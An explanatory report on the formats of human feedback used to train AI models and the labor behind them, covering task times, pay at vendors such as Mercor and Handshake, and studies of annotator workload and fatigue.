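# The labor economics of feedback formats for training AI systems

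## What are the feedback formats, and who supplies the feedback?

Human feedback is the judgments and examples that people produce to train or test an AI model. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Because predicting text is a different task from answering questions well, developers add a second stage, called post-training, in which people show the model good answers or judge the ones it gives. This report calls the people who do this work annotators, whatever their job title. Many work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their output to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

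A feedback format is the form in which the developer collects a person's judgment, and it can be anything from a click to an essay. The choice of format affects how long a task takes, whom the vendor has to hire and what the developer pays. It also limits what the model can learn from an hour of a person's work.

### One question in every format

Suppose a user asks, "My train leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. Can I catch the 16:10 bus?" Answer A is curt but correctly says no, because the train arrives at 16:15. Answer B is friendly and adds a tip about which door to stand near, but it wrongly puts the arrival at 16:05.

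| Format | Definition | What the annotator does with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | A yes-or-no verdict on one answer | Gives A a thumbs up and B, seen separately, a thumbs down |
| Pairwise comparison | A choice of the better of two answers, sometimes with a strength of preference | Picks A, perhaps as "much better" |
| Ranking | An ordering of three or more answers from best to worst | Needs more answers first; with a C that is right and also suggests a later bus, orders them C, A, B |
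| Critique | Written or highlighted comments on what is right or wrong in an answer | Highlights "16:05" in B and notes that the sum should come to 16:15 |
| Demonstration | An answer that a person writes or performs for the model to imitate | Sets both aside and writes a good answer from nothing |
| Edit | A person's correction of a model's answer | Changes the time in B, then has to replace the tip about the door, which no longer helps |
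| Rubric | A written list of criteria against which people or models score many answers | Writes: gives 16:15 (5 points); says the user misses the bus (3 points); suggests an alternative (1 point) |

In every row, somebody has to work out when the train arrives, because the question requires it whatever the format. The format changes how many answers the annotator reads and how much he or she writes afterwards.

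The formats also differ in what they leave out. A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are wrong, whereas two binary verdicts can mark both as wrong. Neither format records the reason. A critique does, but someone still has to produce the better answer. An edit supplies that answer by revising the original, so it falls between a critique and a demonstration. A rubric is different because its author need not have seen A or B. It takes a lot of work to write, but it can then be used to grade a thousand answers to the same question.

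### What each format trains

Developers use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, in which they give the model the question and adjust its parameters to make each word of the annotator's answer more probable. They can use finished edits the same way. An edit also provides a comparison at no extra cost, because the corrected answer is presumably better than the original.

Comparisons and rankings usually feed a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers in a person's place. In the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built at OpenAI, the penalty for one pair, where the annotator preferred A to B, is

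loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is the log odds that an annotator would prefer the first answer. A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons alone cannot establish whether an answer is good in absolute terms. OpenAI's researchers set the zero of their scale at the average score of the annotators' own demonstrations. After training the reward model, the developer runs reinforcement learning, in which the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

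Direct preference optimization, a later method, uses the same pairs, so the annotator's work doesn't change, but it skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference.

Some training methods use binary labels and don't need pairs of answers. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which pushes the model towards each answer marked good and away from each answer marked bad. This suits feedback from ordinary users, who normally see a single answer and may click thumbs up or thumbs down beneath it. Developers can also fine-tune a model on people's critiques, and that model can then find faults in new answers or revise them. With a rubric, a person or another model checks an answer against each criterion, and the total score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

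### Demonstrations and rankings in one pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, remains the standard example of using two feedback formats together. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. It used a screening test to select people who were good at spotting harmful text and sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

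The contractors first wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. The contractors then ranked model answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the reward model. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, using the reward model to score its answers.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose rankings over single pairs to collect comparisons faster. Each contractor ordered between four and nine answers at a time. An ordering of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Some of these pairs are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, the pair A and C adds no information. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, and identifying one of them takes about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent choices would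 carry. This redundancy caused a problem in training. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate judgments, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together.

The results made the approach famous. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Training GPT-3 on demonstrations improved its answers, and adding the rankings improved them further.

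The study holds the year, the vendors and the pool of annotators roughly constant, which few later sources do, but two other differences make the comparison between rankings and demonstrations uneven. The ranking stage started from a model that demonstrations had already improved, and the two formats used different prompts. Contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts themselves, while users of OpenAI's service submitted about four in five of the ranking prompts. The 13,000 figure also overstates the amount of writing involved, because the researchers built several training examples from some of the instructions.

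### What developers buy now

Developers still pay people to judge chatbot answers, but they now also pay for much longer tasks. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators about this for a feature in The Verge, which also circulates in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). According to Dzieza, models that learned from ratings became good at sounding clever but not reliable enough to use. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model improve by trial and error. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so developers pay professionals to write rubrics that serve as one.

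Some annotators write these rubrics, others grade them, and others use them to judge answers. Some write demonstrations in the form of ideal answers, which the trade calls "golden outputs". A "reasoning trace" is a demonstration that spells out each step towards the answer in the style of a model's reasoning. Annotators also write "stumpers", requests that the current model fails. On the largest projects, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants role-play a firm and produce a hundred or more files about an invented business decision. A second team then uses the files to set problems for the model.

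Handshake, a student job site that became a vendor, sells something similar. According to 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), it finds people who have done a given job, reproduces their files and software, and sets tasks with checkable criteria inside that copy. The specialist does the work, and the model practises in the same environment.

A single paid task now often combines several feedback formats, which complicates comparisons between them. On her first project, an annotator whom Dzieza calls Katya had to invent a user's question, write the ideal answer and list in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. Her hourly rate covered the prompt, the demonstration and the rubric together, so nobody can say how much she was paid for each.

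### From developer to vendor to annotator

Katya's hiring shows how the chain works. A recruitment firm advertised copywriting at $45 an hour and up. The link led to Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, where an AI system interviewed her by webcam. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined a chat channel with several hundred others, and their finished tasks went to reviewers. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project was paused two days after she started and cancelled soon afterwards.

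This secrecy is normal in the industry. Projects have code names, and contracts forbid annotators who discover the client's identity from telling even their colleagues. Workers who describe their jobs can therefore usually identify the vendor but seldom the developer, let alone what the developer did with the data.

Mercor is the vendor with the most complete public figures. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion and put the company's network at more than five million experts. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), while 凤凰网 gives 30,000 as the number active in a week. On either count, well under 1% of the network is active. Scale AI's claim to more than 700,000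 people with degrees calls for the same caution, since the number of people registered doesn't show how much labour they supply.

Revenue is a more reliable guide. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays figures from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and its annualized revenue was $2 billion by June. About 91% of the half-year's revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Many annotators therefore depend, through one intermediary, on the plans of a few buyers. Handshake has grown at a similar pace. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put its annualized revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion,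 up from $550 million.

### Three ideas about pay

Annotators earn either a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per completed task, or an hourly wage. AITraining.jobs' *Record Videos at Home for AI* lists a flat $70 from the vendor Mindrift for a set of short home videos. The same job board's *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert* page also lists a job evaluating prompts and responses at $40 to $70 an hour. With a piece rate, the annotator bears the risk of a slow task. The videos pay $70 an hour if they take one hour, but $20 an hour if they take three and a half. Under an hourly wage, the buyer would have paid for the extra time.

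Time limits blur the distinction between hourly pay and piece rates. Mercor's software records working time to the second, and managers threaten to remove people who finish too slowly. Chris, a former television writer in Dzieza's feature, began turning off the timer while he read instructions, and when he passed the limit he turned it off again and kept working unpaid. Another annotator's time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Someone who still needed eight hours but recorded only three and a half would earn 44% of the advertised hourly rate. Anyone who hides extra time this way is effectively paid a piece rate, because they earn the hourly rate multiplied by the time limit however long the task takes.

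Effective hourly pay is earnings divided by all the hours given to the job, including unpaid training and waiting. Suppose an annotator earns $45 an hour for 20 logged hours in a week, but also spends 5 unpaid hours on instructions and 5 waiting at the keyboard for tasks. She earns $900 for 30 hours, or $30 an hour. How much waiting to count is a matter of judgment. Half an hour spent watching a chat channel for the next batch clearly counts, but it is harder to decide how to count the five weeks during which a screenwriter named Mimi kept hearing that her project was about to start.

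The third idea is the gap between what the buyer pays and what the annotator receives. 茄子 reports that Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so a developer spends about $1.50 for each dollar that reaches an annotator. Mercor's payroll of $4 million a day is consistent with this, since it comes to nearly $1.5 billion a year, a little over two-thirds of the June revenue rate. 虎嗅网 reports that Handshake pays out 60% to 70%, which leaves it about $300 million of its $1 billion. These shares are averages over everything the two companies sell, so we can't tell from them whether a vendor keeps more of the price of a comparison than of a demonstration.

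Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 56% by 2030. At that margin, contractors would receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue. Mercor attributes the forecast to growth and a changing mix of business, so contractors' share could fall substantially without any cut in their hourly rates.

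## How long does each format take?

Whether a piece rate or a time limit is generous depends on how long the task takes. For binary feedback and comparisons, the click takes only a second or so, but the annotator first has to read the answers and often check them, which can take an hour. People commonly believe these formats are quicker than critiques and demonstrations because they count the time spent clicking or writing, not the time spent reading and checking.

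### A model of task time

A feedback task has up to four parts: reading, checking, deciding and writing. As a sum,

time = q + n(r + c) + kd + w

The annotator spends q minutes reading the question and any background documents once, then r minutes reading and c minutes checking each of n answers. The annotator also makes k decisions, which take d minutes each, and writes for w minutes. The formats differ mainly in n, k and w.

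| Format | Answers to read and check | Decisions | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | 1 | 1 | None |
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | None |
| Ranking of four | 4 | Up to 5 | None |
| Critique | 1 or more | One for each passage that deserves a comment | Comments or labels |
| Edit | 1 | One for each passage that needs changing | Corrections |
| Demonstration | None | Made while writing | The whole answer, after any research |
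| Scoring with a finished rubric | 1 | One for each criterion | None |

Suppose an answer takes 2 minutes to read, a decision takes half a minute, the question is short and nothing needs checking. Binary feedback on one answer then takes 2.5 minutes, and comparing two answers takes 4.5. Ranking four answers takes 8 minutes of reading and up to 2.5 minutes of sorting, because sorting them never requires more than five well-chosen comparisons. The total is at most 10.5 minutes, or 1.75 minutes for each of the six pairwise comparisons that the ranking implies.

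The figure of 1.75 minutes makes ranking look slightly faster than it is, because the six pairs overlap. Ranking four answers gives about as much information as 4.6 independent choices, so it takes 2.3 minutes per choice, still only half as long as judging a separate pair. The calculation also assumes that the annotator remembers the first answer when judging the fourth. Rereading adds 2 minutes per answer.

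Each format takes much longer if the annotator has to check the answers. If each answer needs 10 minutes of checking, binary feedback takes 12.5 minutes, a pair 24.5 and a ranking of four up to 50.5. But one check is often enough for all the answers. In the example of the train and the bus, the annotator works out the arrival time once and can then mark any number of answers. If a single 10-minute check is enough, the pair takes only 14.5 minutes and the ranking 20.5. Two people giving separate binary verdicts would each have to do the check, so they would need 25 minutes in total.

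In the model, writing time also matters more for shorter tasks. A comment that takes 2 minutes to write adds 44% to the time for the 4.5-minute pair but only 8% for the 24.5-minute pair.

### Writing an answer or choosing one

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI project, timed both demonstrations and comparisons. The project trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with quoted references. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average, during which the annotator searched with a simple browser, collected quotations and wrote an answer. A comparison took about 10 minutes, during which the annotator chose between two model-written answers, each with its references.

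Each comparison took ten minutes because the full procedure involved much more than choosing an answer. Annotators read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy each source was, and marked every claim for relevance and support. They then did the same for the second answer, rated the pair on several qualities, and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, the full procedure was compulsory in only a tenth of tasks, and in the rest annotators could skip everything except the overall verdict. OpenAI trained only on that verdict and merged "much better" with "better", so each comparison was reduced to a preference for the first answer, a preference for the second, or a tie.

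Nakano and colleagues reduced the amount of checking by telling annotators not to do their own research and to judge only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. Without the references, a comparison might well have taken as long as a demonstration.

The same developer used both formats in the same period, with contractors from the same two sources, and more than nine in ten questions in each format came from one Reddit forum. However, the individual questions differed, and the times are rounded averages. The project collected about 21,500 comparisons and 6,200 demonstrations. At the average times, that comes to roughly 3,600 hours of comparing and 1,550 hours of demonstrating, so comparisons took more than twice as much labour in total, although each one was quicker.

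### Adding reasons to a choice

An annotator who has read two answers closely enough to choose between them presumably already has some reasons. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), recording those reasons as highlighted critiques increased the time for an A/B choice by 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds.

The tasks required a lot of reading. The researchers collected Yelp reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and AI research papers, and had GPT-4.1 write difficult questions about them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, wrote two answers to each question. In a pilot, three annotators explained in their own words what they liked and disliked, and the researchers turned these comments into a checklist of 39 reasons. Four new annotators then highlighted good and bad passages, ticked the reasons that applied,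 chose the better answer and briefly explained their choice.

The extra 36 seconds is surprisingly little. Annotators added an average of about ten highlights and forty ticks to each pair of answers, too many to add in 36 seconds after an ordinary comparison. They probably did much of the marking as they read, which may have made the final choice easier. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly explain that choosing was already hard and forced people to think through their reasons anyway.

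The highlights were useful in training. The researchers had the Llama model rewrite its own answer one disliked passage at a time, and they treated each version in the resulting chain as preferable to the one before it. They then trained the model on these pairs and, separately, on the ordinary A/B choices. In human evaluations, the model trained on the chains had an Elo score of 1634, against 1465 for the model trained on A/B choices and 1383 for the original. The 169-point gap between the two trained models corresponds to the higher-rated one winning about 73% of direct comparisons.

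The advantage didn't come from having more pairs. The chains supplied 1,303 pairs and the plain choices 277, but when the researchers cut the chains to 277 pairs, the score fell only to 1620. The model trained on the highlighted data also had an extra stage of training on the finished rewrites, but that stage alone left the model no better than the original.

The study is small. The training data covered 277 answers, and the human scores came from 263 comparisons over 40 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two methods is 4 to 247 Elo points. Llama-3.1-8B is a weak model by current standards, and the researchers don't know whether the method would improve a frontier model. They calculate that highlighting is more than nine times faster per training pair, but they warn against just counting pairs, because different kinds of pair may not be equally useful for training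 and their method didn't use the A/B choice.

Giving reasons added much more time in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where 21 people each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. Picking a label took just under a minute on average, and explaining the judgment aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, about five times as long. Participants repeated some of the work because they went back over the conversation, the response and their own verdict to explain them. The timing method also widened the gap, because *PERSONAJUDGE* removed pauses of more than 30 seconds from the labeling stage but counted the full length of the recordings in the explanation stage. That doesn't fully explain the large contrast with the 9% figure. Giving reasons seems to add little time when annotators mark them during a long read, but much more when they have to reconstruct them after a short one.

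Practice can affect annotation time as much as format does. For *Exposía* (2026), a dataset of student research proposals and reviews, raters who wrote inline comments and scored each proposal against criteria needed 2 to 4 hours early in the semester. With experience they needed 1 to 2 hours, the same time the researchers report for scoring alone. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a study that times newcomers on one format and experienced annotators on another could easily mistake the effect of practice for an effect of format.

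### Comparing or scoring

Comparing might be quicker than scoring because the annotator doesn't have to settle on a number. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned to one of two versions. Workers in the first version gave every item a number, such as the age of a person in a photograph, while those in the second saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. Comparing randomly assigned workers within each task keeps the subject, platform and year the same, so this is much stronger evidence about format than a comparison between projects.

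Comparing was faster in all seven tasks in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), with savings from 27% for rating advertising taglines to 56% for guessing ages. Carelessness doesn't explain the saving, because the comparisons also had lower error or disagreement in six of the seven tasks. Two of the timings differ sharply between the 2014 and 2015 versions of the paper. Comparing spelling mistakes, for example, took 144 seconds in the 2014 version and 316 in the 2015 version. Comparing was still faster in every task in both versions.

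There is a catch, however. Workers who compared saw the same items but answered half as many questions. The description of the pairs suggests this, and a later reanalysis, *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), supports it. For six of the tasks it counts 3,688 pairs of items across the two versions. Those tasks had 74 items between them, and 100 workers who each met every item in exactly one pair would produce 3,700. Dividing the 2015 times by the number of answers gives a different picture:

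| Task | Items | Comparing, total | Per choice | Scoring, total | Per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in photographs | 10 | 31 s | 6 s | 70 s | 7 s |
| Piano notes | 10 | 66 s | 13 s | 134 s | 13 s |
| Image search results | 20 | 105 s | 11 s | 185 s | 9 s |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 84 s | 11 s | 144 s | 9 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 316 s | 79 s | 525 s | 66 s |
| Taglines | 10 | 251 s | 50 s | 342 s | 34 s |

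A single choice was therefore no quicker than a single score in most of these tasks, and for taglines it took about 50% longer. Comparing still saved time per item, because each choice covered two items. The saving was smallest for taglines, which workers had to read and judge for originality, clarity and relevance, and largest for faces, which they could judge at a glance. Comparing also gave less information. Splitting ten taglines into five pairs and choosing one from each leaves most of the order unknown, whereas scoring all ten gives a complete, if noisy, order.

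Two more recent results fit this pattern. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants took about 10 seconds to rate a caption, and comparing gave no significant advantage. The same paper cites an experiment by Bethi and colleagues in which people took 27 seconds to rate a work of art but only 10 to compare two. The caption paper concludes that comparing helps more when the task is complicated. Under the time model, the difference may also be that reading the caption took up much of the 10 seconds and left little decision time to save, whereas a viewer can see a painting quickly and then struggle to give it a number.

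Scoring against a rubric involves many more decisions than giving a single number. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to judge work on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client about a merger agreement. Claude Opus 4.6 had completed each task at three deliberately different levels of quality. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices, and the choices took less than half as much time as the scores.

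Grading with a rubric took longer even though a pair contains twice as much text, probably because a rubric requires more decisions. Under the earlier assumptions, a rubric of 20 criteria would take 2 minutes of reading and 10 of deciding, compared with 4.5 minutes for a pair. Neither subject matter nor expertise explains the difference, because Yang and colleagues drew both kinds of judgment from one pool of experts working on the same tasks. The comparison even favours the rubrics, because it leaves out the time other lawyers spent writing them.

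### A choice can take an hour

Workers on Mechanical Turk needed about 6 seconds to decide which of two people looked older. Other pairwise comparisons take several hundred times as long, although the annotator still clicks on one of two options.

Comparing videos takes at least as long as the videos themselves if raters must watch them in full. In *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026), 59 people recruited online compared video lessons made by AI systems. The website accepted a vote only after both videos had played in full, and it blocked skipping ahead. Participants spent about 70 minutes each and made 246 comparisons in total, or roughly 17 minutes per comparison. The only writing required was a justification of at least eight characters. Charts take less time. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), ten volunteers averaged 148 seconds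 per pair, including the time they spent rating each chart separately before choosing.

Code takes even longer. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers averaged 68 minutes on each pair of plans and programs for testing AI agents. They also had to understand the agent's source code and the logs of its actions. To get more from this reading, the researchers asked for a verdict on each of five dimensions, which averages under 14 minutes per verdict. If a different person had given each verdict, all five would have had to do most of the same reading.

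OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the largest exercise of this kind, is a benchmark built from real work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The experts who created the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. For the 220 public tasks, other experts from the same occupations received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, usually to compare an AI model's version with a professional's. They ranked the work and wrote detailed justifications. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

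In GDPval, an expert's first review of a given task averaged 109 minutes, as measured by OpenAI's monitoring software. Professionals reported that producing the work took 404 minutes, and other experts checked these reports. Producing the work therefore took nearly four times as long as judging it, or about five times as long using the 9.5-hour average that the paper gives elsewhere for the same tasks. In WebGPT, the ratio was only 1.5. The gap is widest when the work would fill a professional's day, but even then a reviewer who only has to pick a winner needs almost two hours.

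OpenAI had each model attempt each task three times and had three experts grade every attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, they would take one person close to a full working year.

Experts did not always agree, even after spending this much time. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71% between experts who graded the same work and 66% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5, which did not need an hour for each comparison.

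The five-point gap looks small partly because the experts often disagreed with each other. Choosing between win and loss at random would produce 50% agreement, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the automated grader was 16 points above. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably. The grader also agreed with experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour answers like their own. OpenAI continued to recommend human experts.

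*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, used the same tasks and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compare an AI model's work with a professional's. Gemini's judgments matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 cases, or 72%. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the newer study gave the judge a rubric and counted ties as wins for the AI model, which removes one way to disagree. With only 32 cases, Gemini's true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 84%.

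## Which formats tire annotators most?

In an hour, an annotator can make a single comparison of two professional reports or, at the pace people kept up in one experiment, more than 500 comparisons of short video clips. These workloads may not be equally tiring. "Tiring" also covers three burdens that need separate evidence: the mental effort of a task, the decline in an annotator's work over a long session or project, and the distress that the material causes. A format can impose little of one burden and much of another. For example, clicking thumbs down on a description of torture takes almost no effort, but reading the description can be distressing.

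### Measuring workload

Most studies of effort use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (2023) describes six ratings, each on a 100-point scale in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, people also judge how much each of the six matters, and their answers are used as weights. Many researchers drop the weights and take a plain average. *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024) did this and also shortened the scale to 0–10 to make it easier to fill in. Because of such differences, scores from different studies are often not comparable. A plain average also gives physical demand a sixth of the total, which understates how demanding desk work feels.

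Other methods don't rely on people's own ratings. In a secondary-task test, participants watch for a signal, such as a circle changing colour, while doing their main task. Slow reactions suggest that the main task is taking up their attention. Researchers detect decline over time by looking for falling agreement, faster clicking and long runs of the same answer. None of these methods is much use for measuring distress. The NASA-TLX frustration score covers feeling insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed, so a clumsy interface can raise it as easily as a disturbing text.

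### Effort by format

The broadest comparison is *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021). Its 144 online participants each tried demonstration, binary feedback, pairwise comparison and critique. Half worked on landing a simulated spacecraft and half on one-word captions for photographs. To critique, they used a slider to select the best stretch of a landing, or marked the parts of a photograph that best justified its caption. Each person used all four formats on the same task, and the researchers balanced the order, so differences between people or tasks don't explain the differences between formats.

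Participants rated critique as more effortful and more frustrating than every other format, on both subjects, and spent the most time on it. Comparison felt harder than binary feedback in the landing task. Demonstration was among the easiest formats, which surprised the researchers because it gives people the most freedom in what to produce.

The secondary task gave the opposite result. In the caption task, people reacted to the circle fastest while critiquing, which would normally mean critique was the least demanding format. Koppol and colleagues suggest that critiquing was slower and so gave people more time to watch the circle. Their result for demonstration is hard to apply to chatbots, because participants demonstrated by typing one word or steering briefly, rather than by researching and writing an ideal answer. Participants also answered only five questions per format, too few to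 tire anyone.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran longer sessions, in which 20 people spent 30 minutes marking clips of a simulated robot as good or bad and another 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips. Participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Since each comparison covers two clips, they judged about 17 clips a minute when comparing, roughly a quarter more than when rating, which may partly explain why comparing felt harder. Overall, they liked the two formats equally, and one participant preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

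Physical demonstrations require extra physical effort. In a robot-teaching study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) found that people who chose between a robot arm's possible movements rated physical demand at 3.8, against 31.7 for people who had moved an arm by hand. Overall workload differed much less, at 17.4 against 24.2, and physical demand accounted for about two-thirds of that gap. Without that item, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. These scores don't establish whether cognitive workload differed, because the study compared separate groups of 12 and its figures are compatible with demonstrations being anywhere from 9 points lighter to 15 points heavier.

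The same study also found that workload fell significantly when the robot told participants which aspect of the movement to focus on. This result is more reliable than the first because it compares the same people under different conditions. Clear guidance on what to look for may therefore save as much effort as changing the format.

Editing seems to take less effort than demonstrating when the model already does most of the job well. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that participants in a drone simulator reported less mental demand, time pressure and effort when they corrected the AI's flying than when they flew the drones themselves. Only 11 of the 30 people who signed up gave demonstrations and completed the survey.

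Correcting text can be harder work than ranking it. In *onPanda*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to produce good descriptions of images in three ways. On an adapted NASA-TLX workload scale from 0 to 10, ranking four answers scored 5.4 and rewriting a model's answer scored 6.8. The researchers' own tool, in which the annotator replaces the first wrong word and the model rewrites everything after it, scored 3.1. One annotator found ranking taxing because they had to keep so much text in mind. The typical ranking took half as long as the typical rewrite, but a few difficult rankings took so long that the averages were close, at 684 seconds for ranking and 711 for rewriting.

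A test in which three people tried the makers' own product can't show which formats are most tiring, and each method also ran on different software. Still, scores for rewriting and word-by-word correction, which are both forms of editing, differed by 3.7 points, while scores for ranking and rewriting differed by only 1.4. If larger studies find the same pattern, software design may matter more than format.

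Low workload scores can also mean that people skipped part of the work. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found no significant increase in workload when people saw several model answers instead of one. Reading more text properly takes more effort, so the researchers suspect some participants didn't engage with all of it.

### Long sessions

Survey researchers call this satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. People sometimes go further and knowingly give wrong answers to shorten a questionnaire, as *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes in its review of earlier work. Some feedback formats make such shortcuts easy to hide. A tired annotator can click either side of a pair and still be right half the time, or leave a ranking in its original order. Reviewers can spot an empty comment box or a two-line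 demonstration much more easily.

Pareto, a company that sells annotation work, warns in its guide *Annotation fatigue* that long projects exhaust annotators and lower data quality. It is harder to show that fatigue causes the decline. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over about ten weeks, the median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and two of the students gave increasingly long runs of the same label. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last.

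Two findings count against fatigue as the explanation for this pattern. Quick labels were no less likely to agree than slow ones, and the students sped up most well before agreement fell most sharply. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students had labelled the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, which spread the work out. The early batches were therefore labelled closer together in time, but the students were also fresher then, and the data can't fully separate the two effects. The students may also have been working side by side, since a kappa of 0.98 is surprisingly high for tweets that were often ambiguous.

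Random ordering gives cleaner evidence of fatigue because the items that come late differ between respondents. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, shuffled the blocks of a long survey about the tasks in an occupation and found that tasks received lower ratings when they came later. Annotators' scores might also fall over a long session. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, recommend giving each annotator a different order and recording the time spent on each item. Varying the order stops the effects of tiredness from falling on the same answers every time, though it doesn't make annotators less tired.

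*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), however, found that quality unexpectedly held steady among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who completed large numbers of image descriptions, questions or yes-or-no checks. The quality of a worker's first few tasks also predicted the quality of their much later work. But these workers could stop whenever they liked, so those who tired may have left before their work suffered. An annotator who fears losing a place on a project has more reason to continue when tired.

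Some researchers test annotators' stamina by seeing who drops out. To find reliable raters of machine-written summaries, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, gave 200 Mechanical Turk workers a qualification test, which 26 passed. An endurance test followed, with ten tasks that paid $0.75 each and took about an hour in total. In each task, the worker read a document and scored four summaries of it from 1 to 10. Nineteen workers finished the first task and 12 finished all ten.

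One of the 12 workers submitted most of the tasks in less time than an average person needs to read the document, and removing this worker raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.40 to 0.45. The test therefore selects people who will keep working for about $7.50 an hour, including any who save effort by not reading the documents. Zhang and colleagues needed at least eight tasks from each worker to distinguish the scores from random clicking, so a shorter test would have been more likely to miss such cases.

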